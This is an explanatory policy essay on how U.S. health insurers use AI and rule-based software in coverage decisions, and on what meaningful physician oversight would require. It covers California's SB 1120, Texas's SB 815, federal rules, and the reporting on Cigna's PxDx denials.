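# Physician oversight of health insurers' AI: what meaningful human review of coverage decisions would require

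## How insurers decide what care to cover, and where AI enters

Health insurers in the United States do not automatically pay for the care a doctor orders. For many expensive services, the insurer first judges medical necessity, meaning whether the patient's condition warrants a type of care that the policy covers. This process, called utilization review, can happen before treatment, as a required approval (prior authorization); during treatment (concurrent review); or afterwards, when the bill arrives. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from a health policy research organisation, treats these reviews as parts of one cycle, and insurers now use AI throughout it.

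Patients have sued over some of these systems, arguing that an algorithm led insurers to deny care they needed. Doctors' organisations and legislators want physicians in charge, but "physician oversight" can mean deciding each case, supervising how a system is built, or monitoring its output across thousands of cases. Which of these would help a given patient depends largely on where in the process the software acts.

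### One request, from the bedside to the outside reviewer

In an invented but ordinary case, a 62-year-old woman breaks her hip, has surgery and moves to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation. She has a plan from the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, the public exchange for individual insurance, and her insurer has approved 14 days at the facility. On day 11 she can walk the length of a corridor with a frame but cannot manage stairs, and she lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift. The facility's doctor asks for ten more days.

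The facility sends the request as a form with a diagnosis, a number of days and some attached notes. Insurers have no direct access to the patient's chart, and the summaries they rely on often come from non-clinical staff, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). The provider may already be using software at this stage, such as AI scribes that write up visits and tools that assemble the paperwork. If the file omits the stairs, no one who handles the request later will know about them unless someone calls the facility.

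At intake, the insurer's first step, staff or software turn the fax or upload into structured data and attach it to the right member. The most detailed public account of what software does at this stage is in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of the state insurance regulators. One insurer reported that its vendor, Cohere, automatically digitises documents, splits them into blocks of related text, and extracts items such as clinical indications.

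The insurer then compares the request with the coverage criteria, the written clinical rules for judging requests. For extra rehabilitation days, the criteria might include whether the patient still needs skilled therapy every day, whether she is improving, and whether she could safely get the same care at home. Many insurers let software approve requests that clearly meet the criteria. Requests the software does not approve go to a person.

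That person is usually a nurse who works for the insurer. The nurse reads the file or a summary of it, asks for any missing documents, and approves the request if it meets the criteria. If it doesn't seem to meet them, the nurse normally refers it to the medical director, the physician responsible for the insurer's utilization review, or to a doctor working under the medical director. The physician then examines the individual request before any denial is issued, a step called case review. Legal requirements for a physician's involvement at this step vary between states and programmes. The physician may approve ten days, four, or none. Approving four also counts as a denial, formally called an adverse determination, which is any decision to deny, reduce or end coverage because the insurer judges the care not medically necessary.

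The patient now gets a denial letter, which software may have drafted. She or her doctor can file an internal appeal, asking the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds the denial, the ACA lets people with private coverage request external review by an entity independent of the plan. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, a plan that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

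### Four kinds of software

"Coverage model" is shorthand for any AI system that predicts, recommends, summarises or decides in utilization review. The term covers very different systems, and it is a poor fit for the oldest kind of automation, which many definitions of AI exclude.

The oldest kind is the fixed rule. A programmer specifies, for example, that the system should approve up to five extra days after hip surgery if the therapist has documented daily therapy and progress. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access can read the rule. Insurers have long used such decision trees to generate approvals, but fixed rules can also deny claims. KFF describes a Labor Department case alleging that a large third-party administrator, a company that processes claims for employers' plans, denied claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each. The case ended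 in a settlement that included a fund for the patients. The allegations did not necessarily involve any AI.

A predictive model uses past cases to make an estimate, such as how many days of rehabilitation a patient of a given age, diagnosis and mobility will need, or how likely a request is to meet the medical necessity standard. Cohere's tool, as the insurer described it to the NAIC, looks for patterns linking patients' attributes to past authorizations that clinicians had reviewed. The tool approves a request when p ≥ t, where p is the estimated probability that the request meets the standard and t is a threshold set in advance. A request below the threshold has not formally failed the standard.

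The length-of-stay prediction is the more awkward case. Suppose the model had predicted a 15-day stay for our patient. The nurse who opens the request on day 11 sees that number, and ten more days look like an exception that somebody must justify, even though the model hasn't denied anything. The model also probably has no data on the third-floor flat. Stanford Health Policy reports that tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on support at home.

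Language models that summarise records affect what the reviewer sees. One insurer told the NAIC that it uses a tool to extract and display information from scanned clinical documents so that clinicians can review cases faster, and that clinicians must review and edit the output. Another was exploring summaries of clinical notes. These tools may invent facts, but omissions are harder to spot because a summary that leaves out a relevant detail can read as smoothly as one that includes it. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) worry that assembled evidence and summaries give medical reviewers an idea of the right answer before they have looked for themselves.

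Finally, some tools draft correspondence, including the letters that explain a denial. When the letter is written after the decision, a clearer one would help patients appeal. But if a draft denial with its reasons is already in the file when the physician opens it, the physician can sign it with less work than it would take to disagree.

Insurers can use a fixed rule or an approval threshold to make a decision outright, while a prediction, a summary or an early draft can shape a decision that a person formally makes. Several insurers told the NAIC that their vendors may automate only approvals and that humans make every denial. Even if that is accurate, it is unclear how much of the reviewer's view of a case came from the software.

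### How many insurers use it

The NAIC survey is the usual source for how common AI use is among health insurers. Sixteen states conducted it under their power to examine insurers, and 93 companies responded between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 78 (84%) said they currently used AI or machine learning for some purpose, which could be marketing or fraud detection. Another figure in circulation, 92%, is higher because it includes companies that were only planning to use AI or exploring it. It comes from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the survey work.

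Mello and colleagues report that 37% of the insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding whether and how much to pay on a bill) and 56% for utilization management broadly defined. These figures probably include companies that did not yet use AI but expected to within a year. The survey report has a table of how far along each company was in each area, and all three percentages match exactly when those companies are added to the ones with AI already in production.

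| Area | In production | Expected within a year | In production, share of 93 | Both together, share of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 19% | 37% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 10 | 33% | 44% |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 10 | 45% | 56% |

On this reading, about a fifth of the insurers were using AI in prior authorization at the start of 2025, and 37% was a forecast for a year later. That forecast may well have come true since. The survey is also not fully consistent. Of the 76 companies that sold individual policies, 29 (38%) said they had AI in production for reviewing prior authorization requests for approval, more than the 18 companies in the overall table. The answers support only a rough estimate of between a fifth and two fifths.

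Nine of the 76 companies used, planned or were exploring AI to review requests for denial, and only four had it in production. The report's executive summary counts all nine as users when it states that 12% of companies use AI for denying prior authorizations. The press release (NAIC, 2025) lists prior authorization among the things for which insurers "currently use or are exploring" AI, and people repeating it could easily drop "or are exploring".

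The survey also covered only individual, group and student medical policies, so it excludes Medicare Advantage. Its definition of AI includes generalized linear models, such as ordinary regression, but excludes scorecards and other processes that follow steps fixed in advance. An insurer that uses only a regression therefore counts as an AI user, but a rule engine that denies claims in bulk would not count as AI.

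### Why both sides want automation

The volume of requests is itself a reason to automate the easy approvals. Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization determinations in 2024, or 1.7 per enrollee, up from 49.8 million the year before, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They approved 48.7 million in full, more than nine in ten. Nurses who review those requests could spend that time on harder cases. Mello and colleagues regard automatic approval of clearly allowable requests as one of the most promising uses of AI in coverage decisions.

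Doctors and hospitals are also buying AI, because prior authorization takes staff time and contributes to burnout, and an incomplete form can cause a sound request to fail. They want it to fill in the forms, check them for gaps and draft appeals. Insurers are buying AI to read the requests and appeals, which is why some people describe an arms race.

Patients mostly want faster decisions, but the case for using AI to provide them is slightly narrower than it sounds because most decisions are already quick. KFF found from the largest insurers' own disclosures that the median standard request in 2025 took about a day in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace. Existing automation may explain some of that speed. Yet in a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said that in the past two years their insurer had delayed care they had asked for. The long waits presumably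 involve requests that someone queries or denies, and approving easy cases faster helps those patients only if it frees reviewers to work on their requests.

Reviews cost money, which gives an insurer some reason not to review everything. Mello and colleagues warn that AI, by making reviews cheaper, could "supercharge a flawed process". An insurer might then review services that it used to cover without review. They stress that insurers have incentives in both directions, and that there is little evidence of what the tools have done so far.

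### Denials and appeals

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total, up from 6.4% in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, about 470,000. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials in whole or in part, about 380,000, compared with 81.7% in 2023. Nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million or so denials.

The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, does not measure the share of all denials that were wrong, because only a selected few are appealed and some appeals succeed because a missing document turns up. In an older federal review, experts re-examined a sample of denials for the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services and judged 13% of the prior authorization denials to be errors, as APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association, reported. That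 figure is very different from the overturn rate. The errors arose in both manual and computerized review.

Newer figures are available for 2025 because federal rules now require insurers to publish them. KFF found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests, and that 67% of appeals against those denials succeeded. The figures were 14% and 47% in Medicaid managed care, and 18% and 43% in the Marketplace. These averages are weighted by enrolment and cover only the largest insurers, so the difference between 7.7% and 12% in Medicare Advantage is not evidence that denials rose.

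Averages also obscure the results for the kind of care our patient needs. The inspector general examined June 2024 requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers for care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the results, which the table shows alongside what traditional Medicare paid for an average stay in 2023.

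| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Average payment per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | $43,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | $24,000 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | $16,000 |

An initial denial delayed care by an average of five to six days. Insurers overturned 95% of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed, and HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes from this that some patients had initially been refused care they needed. The same review found that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of all skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and insurers later reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials that patients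 appealed. UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth, which also decides requests for other insurers. In the companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Anyone who wants to put physicians in charge of the process has to consider which company's physicians they would be, because the patient's insurer may not be the company that reviews the request.

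### Who regulates which plans

States regulate the policies that insurers sell to individuals and employers. The Labor Department oversees private employers' plans under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. When an employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer only to administer them, ERISA overrides most state insurance law. KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees Medicare Advantage. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes through private plans, is subject to federal rules and each state's contracts with its insurers.

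CMS now uses AI too. Since January 2026, it has run a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which AI companies help conduct prior authorization for selected services in traditional Medicare. The big insurers work in several insurance markets, with different rules in each. According to KFF, UnitedHealth denied 11% of standard requests in Medicaid managed care, 17% in Medicare Advantage and 21% in the Marketplace in 2025.

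## What the proposals mean by physician oversight

In February 2024, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 1120, a bill on insurers' use of AI that he called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. The California Medical Association (CMA), which represents the state's doctors, sponsored it. The legislature amended the bill seven times before it became law that September, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024) and the printed texts. The amendments changed the role the bill gave physicians, and some of the people arguing about the bill described a role it no longer included.

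### From supervising the tool to deciding the denial

An early version of the bill required health plans to ensure that "a licensed physician supervises the use of artificial intelligence decisionmaking tools" whenever the tools informed a decision to approve, modify or deny a request. The California Hospital Association (2024) supported that version in March on behalf of more than 400 hospitals. It argued that insurers relied too heavily on automated claims processing, and that patients ended up in hospital unnecessarily when they could not get post-acute care in time.

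The bill did not define "supervises". A physician might supervise a tool by reading every decision it had informed, checking a sample each month, or signing off on the vendor's annual report. The bill did tie supervision to tools in use, so a physician who had only approved the training data would probably not have counted. Within that limit, an insurer could have chosen the interpretation that cost it the least.

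The legislature deleted the sentence on April 15. The amended text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), listed requirements for the software and allowed only a licensed physician or other provider to deny care. That person had to be competent to evaluate the clinical issues and have "the same or similar specialty" as the requesting doctor.

The specialty rule lasted until June. Insurers said it would add costs and go well beyond existing law. The Assembly Committee on Health (2024) recommended deleting it because it would have held reviews that used AI to a stricter rule than reviews that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar requirement for certain prescription drug appeals in 2022, saying patients could already get an independent medical review, California's form of external review. For the hip patient in the earlier example, the deletion means a general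 internist could deny a rehabilitation specialist's request, provided the internist was competent to judge it.

Under the final wording that the California Legislature settled in late August, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The Legislature's July draft required the clinician to consider this information but not to review it.

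SB 1120 changed existing law less than its name suggests. California already barred any "individual" other than a physician or competent professional from denying care as medically unnecessary. An insurer might have argued that this rule did not cover denials issued by software alone, because a program is not an individual. SB 1120 rules out that argument. It still doesn't reserve the decision to physicians, since the competent professional might be a dentist or psychologist, depending on the service.

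The text is less clear about approvals. The sentence about who determines medical necessity is not limited to denials, so read strictly it would stop software from approving any request that depends on medical necessity. But that sentence refers back to the older rule, which covers only denials and modifications, and existing law lets ordinary plan staff approve requests, so automatic approval is probably still lawful. The ban on delay could cause more trouble, because a request that falls below a model's approval threshold waits for a nurse, and the text does not make clear whether the software has then delayed care.

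### The rules for the software itself

The enacted law also sets many conditions for the tools. A tool must base its determination on the patient's own history, record and circumstances, and may not rely solely on a group dataset. It may not discriminate unlawfully, supplant the provider's decision-making, or directly or indirectly harm the patient. Its criteria must comply with an older rule that requires practising clinicians to help develop coverage criteria and plans to evaluate those criteria at least once a year. That rule is easy to apply to written criteria, but it is less clear what it requires of a model that has learned a pattern from past cases and has no written criteria.

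Insurers must also ensure that a tool's "performance, use, and outcomes are periodically reviewed and revised to maximize accuracy and reliability." This duty is separate from deciding individual denials, and the text does not specify who reviews the tool, how often, or which errors to count. An analyst at the vendor could do the review every three years, and no physician would have to see the results.

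The statute comes closest to making a physician responsible for the system in a provision that SB 1120 did not add. A health plan must have a California-licensed medical director who ensures that its review process complies with the whole section, which now includes the AI rules. The director must therefore make sure that somebody reviews the tool, but does not necessarily have to look at the findings. Companies regulated as insurers rather than health plans need such a director only if at least half of the people they insure nationwide are covered in California.

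The Department of Managed Health Care regulates the state's health plans and enforces these rules on them. It checks compliance in its periodic surveys and can fine a plan. A plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime. The department expected the bill to cost it between $3.8 million and $4.8 million a year from mid-2025. Earlier drafts had required that tools be "open to inspection". The final text limits inspection to audits and compliance reviews by the state, so it gives a patient's doctor no right to examine the model. The public can ask for a plan's written policies, which must include disclosures about how the plan uses and oversees its tools.

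### How others described the bill

On July 2, eleven weeks after the supervision sentence was removed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), a briefing for members, still said that plans must ensure that a physician "supervises any AI-based decisions that approve, modify, or deny a patient's care". The list of provisions directly below that statement contains no such duty. The briefing also described physicians as supervising decisions, which sounds much more like examining cases than the early bill's wording, under which they would supervise the use of tools.

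The CMA told the same committee that a physician or other provider would have "final approval of any utilization review decisions" that AI made or assisted. "Any" decision includes approvals, while the bill dealt only with denials, delays and modifications. Medicare Advantage insurers deny about one request in thirteen. At that rate, if AI assisted every decision, clinicians who gave final approval to all of them would handle about thirteen times as many cases as clinicians who handled only denials, and nearly all the extra work would be confirming approvals that no one disputes.

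Staff also reported that insurers objected to clinicians having final approval. The insurers' joint letter, as quoted in the briefing, objects to the specialty rule, which the Assembly had already removed. At the health committee's June 18 hearing, a representative of an insurers' association said she believed the amendments addressed their "one primary concern", according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

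The privacy committee's staff did not specify in their briefing whether physicians would supervise a model's training or its outputs, even though they spent about a page on what can go wrong in training. In one of their examples, a hospital trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients, and one of the most accurate models recommended outpatient care for people with asthma. Patients with asthma had died less often than others in the data, but only because doctors had given them more intensive care. The staff did not ask whether the supervising physician would be expected to find such a problem, or how. No one raised this at the June 18 hearing either, where members asked no questions about the bill before they voted.

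### The arguments for and against

Anna Yap, an emergency physician testifying for the CMA, told the June 18 hearing that the Food and Drug Administration evaluates AI that doctors use to detect disease, while insurers' tools get little independent scrutiny. She said flawed or biased data could be disastrous for patients, so the bill needed "the knowledge and experience of a physician to make the final decision". Senator Becker's office similarly argued that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care.

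I do not think the remedy matches the problem here, or at least it matches only part of it.

The FDA examines a product before doctors use it, whereas a final decision concerns one patient. If a model was trained on biased records, its recommendation may look reasonable for that patient, and a physician reviewing only that patient's file cannot tell that the model makes it more often for one group than for another.

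Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, gave a longer list of reasons for physicians to supervise denials. Someone may enter data wrongly, or a model may give a factor the wrong weight. The software may fall behind medical research. Bias in medicine may carry over into the model, and some decisions need judgment that goes beyond mathematical patterns. A physician who examines the case can supply that judgment, and can catch data-entry errors if the file includes the original notes. Wrong weights and bias are much easier to see across many cases than in one. Updating old criteria is the job of whoever maintains them, although a well-informed reviewer may notice the problem first.

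Insurers replied that they had used automated tools for years to work more efficiently, that they did not use them in isolation, and that "appropriate health professionals" already monitored the tools. The passages the two committees quoted contain no results from this monitoring. The insurers had a stronger case against the specialty rule. If a reviewer is competent to judge a request without AI, using AI is not an obvious reason to require a different specialist, unless disagreeing with software takes more expertise than deciding unaided.

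### Case review, design supervision and output monitoring

Much of this confusion goes away if "oversight" is split according to what the physician actually examines.

In case review, a physician examines one request at a time, before a denial. The physician needs the patient's record, the coverage criteria and the power to approve the request. In the hip patient's case, someone could call the facility at this stage and find out about the stairs. Case review can reveal a missing fact, a misapplied criterion or an unusual patient, but it is a poor way to find an error that looks plausible in each file.

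In design supervision, physicians control a model's purpose, data, reference labels, criteria and thresholds before the insurer uses it. A reference label is the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Asthmatics with pneumonia looked safe in the data because hospitals gave them intensive care. A doctor who knew this might have realised that survival was a bad label for how much care they needed. Physicians would have to repeat this work whenever developers retrain the model or the insurer applies it to a new service. Even careful design supervision can't anticipate everything that staff will do with a tool.

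Output monitoring means continually measuring a model's results across many cases while it is in use. Suppose an insurer that uses a model issues 1,000 denials a month, 100 of them wrongful, and 60 of those 100 involve patients who live alone. If ten physicians split the denials evenly, each sees about ten wrongful ones, about six of them with the same cause. A physician who catches two or three of the six may well attribute them to chance. Someone who compares all 1,000 is more likely to notice that the model makes errors for people who live alone, provided there is an independent way to tell which denials were wrongful. But by then the insurer has already denied care to the patients in the data.

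| | Who acts | When | On what | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | A physician or, under many rules, another competent clinician | Before a denial | One request and the patient's record | Missing facts, misapplied criteria, unusual patients |
| Design supervision | Physicians working with the developers | Before first use and before major changes | Purpose, data, labels, criteria and thresholds | Wrong prediction target, biased data, unsuitable threshold |
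| Output monitoring | Physicians working with statisticians | Continuously during use | Results across many cases | Clusters of wrongful denials, uneven error rates, declining accuracy |

A physician could do any of these jobs and still have no power over the model. A physician reviewing cases can overrule the model's output for one patient without changing its output for the next. One who monitors outputs can find a serious problem and report it to a committee that does nothing. Someone therefore needs explicit authority to change or stop the model, including the power to adjust a threshold, exclude a type of patient or suspend the tool. It also matters whether the insurer's business managers can reverse that person's decisions.

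California law already requires health plans to show that qualified medical providers make medical decisions "unhindered by fiscal and administrative management". It is unclear whether suspending a faulty model counts as a medical decision under this requirement. In 2024, the California Academy of Preventive Medicine asked the legislature to forbid the use of any AI criteria or algorithm in prior authorization without the approval of the medical director or clinical director. This would have given a clinician, usually a physician, a veto before launch, but the enacted text does not include it.

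### Two physicians who might be said to oversee the AI

A physician might sign every denial her company issues without ever having seen the model's error rate. She is doing case review only if she reads the records and is free to approve care, in which case she also meets California's requirement for who may deny it. Even then, she is not monitoring outputs, and this weakens her case review. If she knew that the model tended to underestimate stays for people who live alone, she would know to check whether the hip patient lives alone.

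Her colleague approved the model's training data and sees no cases. He has supervised part of the design, but a model built on good data can still use a bad label, or an approval threshold so high that almost every request goes to manual review. He also does not know whether nurses treat a predicted stay of 15 days as a rough guide or as a limit. His work would probably not have counted as supervising the "use" of the tool under SB 1120's early wording, and the enacted law does not require it.

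An insurer that employed both physicians could truthfully advertise that physicians were involved in building its AI and in every denial, yet no physician there would know how often the model was wrong. California's periodic review requirement would require someone to examine the tool's performance, but that person could be a data analyst who never speaks to either physician.

### Where other proposals fit

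The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest national doctors' organisation, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its *AI state advocacy policy priorities* defines the term as methods and systems that enhance human capabilities and decision-making. This suggests that a human should stay in charge but does not specify what the human does. In a policy on prior authorization that its delegates adopted in June 2023, the AMA calls for closer regulation of insurers' AI, with up-to-date clinical criteria, expert reviewers who have no incentive to deny care, and human examination of patient records before a denial. Most of these requirements concern the review of individual cases. The one for clinical criteria also affects how the AI is designed, but the policy does not call for physicians to approve a model's data or measure its errors.

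Texas went further than California in one respect. California forbids the software to deny care, while Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, forbids utilization review companies to use an automated decision system to make an adverse determination, wholly or partly. The Texas wording could also cover software whose prediction contributes to a person's decision to deny care, although it is unclear how large a contribution would count as "partly". The state insurance commissioner may audit the use of these systems at any time. These audits could serve as output monitoring, but a regulator conducts them, not physicians.

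Federal guidance for Medicare Advantage divides responsibilities differently. According to the Assembly Committee on Health's summary, CMS told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm may assist with coverage decisions if the insurer makes sure it follows the usual rules. A decision based on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes would not comply. Insurers should also check a tool for bias before introducing it, a design duty that falls on the company as a whole.

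Of these texts, the NAIC's December 2023 guidance focuses most on corporate management. It calls for governance, risk controls and internal audits, which could cover both design and outputs, and it leaves open whether a physician takes part. In a June 2024 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress asked CMS to prohibit AI in coverage denials until a systematic review of its use was complete. Their proposal relies more than any other on the power to stop the use of AI, and it would have given that power to the federal government.

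| Proposal | Case review | Design supervision | Output monitoring | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120, early text | One possible meaning of "supervises" | Probably not | Another possible meaning | Not specified |
| SB 1120, as enacted | Required before a denial, by a physician or other competent clinician | Clinicians help develop criteria; no physician approves data or thresholds | Periodic review by an unspecified person | No physician has it |
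| Academy of Preventive Medicine's request | Physician or other professional makes final denials | Medical or clinical director approves the tool | Not part of the request | Medical or clinical director, before use |
| AMA policy, 2023 | Human examines records before a denial | Sound clinical criteria | No specific role for physicians | Not specified |
| Texas SB 815 | Software may not make a denial, even partly | None | Commissioner may audit | Not given to physicians |
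| CMS guidance, 2024 | Decision must rest on the individual patient | Insurer checks for bias before use | Not specified | Not specified |
| NAIC guidance, 2023 | Not specified | Insurer's governance and risk controls | Insurer's internal audit | Left to the insurer |

Lawmakers understandably prefer case review, because a regulator can check whether a licensed person signed a denial, and a patient can understand the promise that a doctor will look at her file. A statute about acceptable error rates is much harder to write, particularly when nobody agrees on how to tell that a denial was wrong. But as a result, physicians have their clearest legal role at the last step, after the software has already influenced what they see.

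### Patients whom state laws do not reach

A state law like SB 1120 protects the hip patient if she lives in that state, because she bought her plan on the Marketplace. If she worked for a large employer that paid its employees' claims itself, ERISA would probably override the state law. ERISA makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, but it does not let states treat a self-insured employer plan as an insurance company. California can therefore regulate a policy that an insurer sells to one employer, but not another employer's plan if that employer hires the insurer only to process claims, even though the same nurse might handle requests under both plans with the same model.

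Patients in self-insured plans have some federal protection. If they appeal a denial that involved a medical judgment, Labor Department rules require the plan to consult a health professional with suitable training who did not take part in the original decision. The rules do not require this for the original denial, which is the stage at which state laws usually require a physician. Most people do not appeal, so many patients in these plans may never get this protection.

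At 65 the patient might move to Medicare Advantage, where federal standards displace most state regulation. Federal rules require a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a request before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 applies to managed care plans in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes, only as long as it does not jeopardise federal funding, according to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI by Payors*. An insurer might give all these patients the same safeguards, if only to avoid running several systems, but state law cannot require it to.

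Congress could narrow the states' reach further by overriding their AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for federal legislation to pre-empt many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order's effect depends on the courts and Congress.

The effect of any federal statute would depend heavily on its wording. If it displaced state laws that specifically regulate AI, California could lose its ban on denials by software, its requirement of periodic review and its explicit right to inspect the tools. Its older rule, that only a physician or competent professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, doesn't mention AI and would be more likely to survive. California would therefore probably keep most of its case review but lose the little output monitoring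 it has. Texas's restriction would be more likely to be displaced than California's older rule because it applies specifically to automated systems.

State insurance regulation might also survive a general federal pre-emption law. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, courts do not normally read a federal statute as overriding state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could avoid this obstacle by mentioning insurance in the law, and insurers could argue that a rule about software is not insurance regulation. The state laws at stake mostly don't apply to workers in self-insured plans, so the outcome would make little difference to them unless Congress also wrote new federal protections.

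## What makes a physician's review of a denial a real decision

An insurer can show a regulator that a licensed physician signed every denial, but the signatures don't prove that the physicians made the decisions. One way to tell is to ask whether the physician would have signed the denial whatever the patient's chart contained. If so, the software or the written criteria made the decision.

### Cigna's 300,000 denials

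In the autumn of 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. One of its medical directors signed the denial letter, which called the test "not medically necessary". According to the news organisation ProPublica, which examined Cigna's internal records with The Capitol Forum, that director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in the same way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

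The system behind these denials, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is a list of tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. When a doctor bills for a completed test, software checks whether the list pairs the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If it does, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director for sign-off. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

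That pace works out to 0.2 seconds a claim, faster than the reported average of 1.2 seconds. Both figures could be right if the doctors occasionally stopped to read. A doctor who read one claim in 600 for ten minutes, and clicked through the rest at 0.2 seconds each, would match the reported average. At that rate, doctors would have read about 500 of the 300,000 claims.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, less than a third of the roughly 340 hours a full-time doctor works in two months. Ten-minute reviews would take 50,000 hours and require about 147 full-time doctors over the same period. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which is about 40 hours of work at the average pace and about 20,000 hours at ten minutes a claim.

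Cigna had a financial reason to avoid the slower kind of review. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a medical director's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company used to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list for faster review. Its staff estimated that this would turn down about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, and Cigna added the test. If each denial had cost even $200 to process in the ordinary way, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, so the change would save money only if nobody did a full review.

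### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) said that PxDx speeds up payment to doctors and covers only about 50 low-cost services, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. It said that the review happens after treatment, so no patient is refused care, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for what it declines to pay. In a longer statement, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the system.

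All of this could be true without affecting ProPublica's main point, because paying most claims quickly doesn't show how the doctors handled the rest. If the 94% also held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials would be the other 6% of about five million claims.

Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) but did not offer another. It also said that its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". That list does not include the patient's medical record. The dispute over review time therefore matters less than it seems to, because a doctor could spend ten minutes on the two billing codes and still not learn that van Terheyden had bone pain.

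Cigna's best argument for denying these claims without a chart review is reasonable for coding mistakes. If the billing office entered the wrong diagnosis, the doctor can resubmit the claim with the right code and Cigna will pay it, which is quicker than having a second physician read the notes. But when van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without the test. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the blood was drawn. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

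It is hard to say how many of the other denials were like his. The chair of a House committee wrote to Cigna that insurers reverse about 80% of certain denials, but ProPublica reported that this figure came from prior authorization, a different process.

Part of the dispute is whether PxDx is AI. AMA reported that its delegates considered a resolution in 2023 that described it as artificial intelligence. Cigna said in a press release that PxDx was neither AI nor an algorithm, and Cigna (2025) repeated in court that it was not an "algorithm", while admitting that it had used PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary. It is hard to accept that PxDx is not an algorithm, because any fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output is one in the ordinary sense. Cigna's claim about AI is more plausible, since a lookup list learns nothing from data. Elizabeth Edwards of the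 National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* that simple rules engines like this cause a lot of the harm. A law that covered only AI could miss the best-known case of doctors signing what a computer gave them. California's law would probably cover PxDx, because it applies to software tools in general.

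### What the court in California has decided

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx, because Cigna had produced a sworn statement to that effect and the plaintiffs had no evidence against it.

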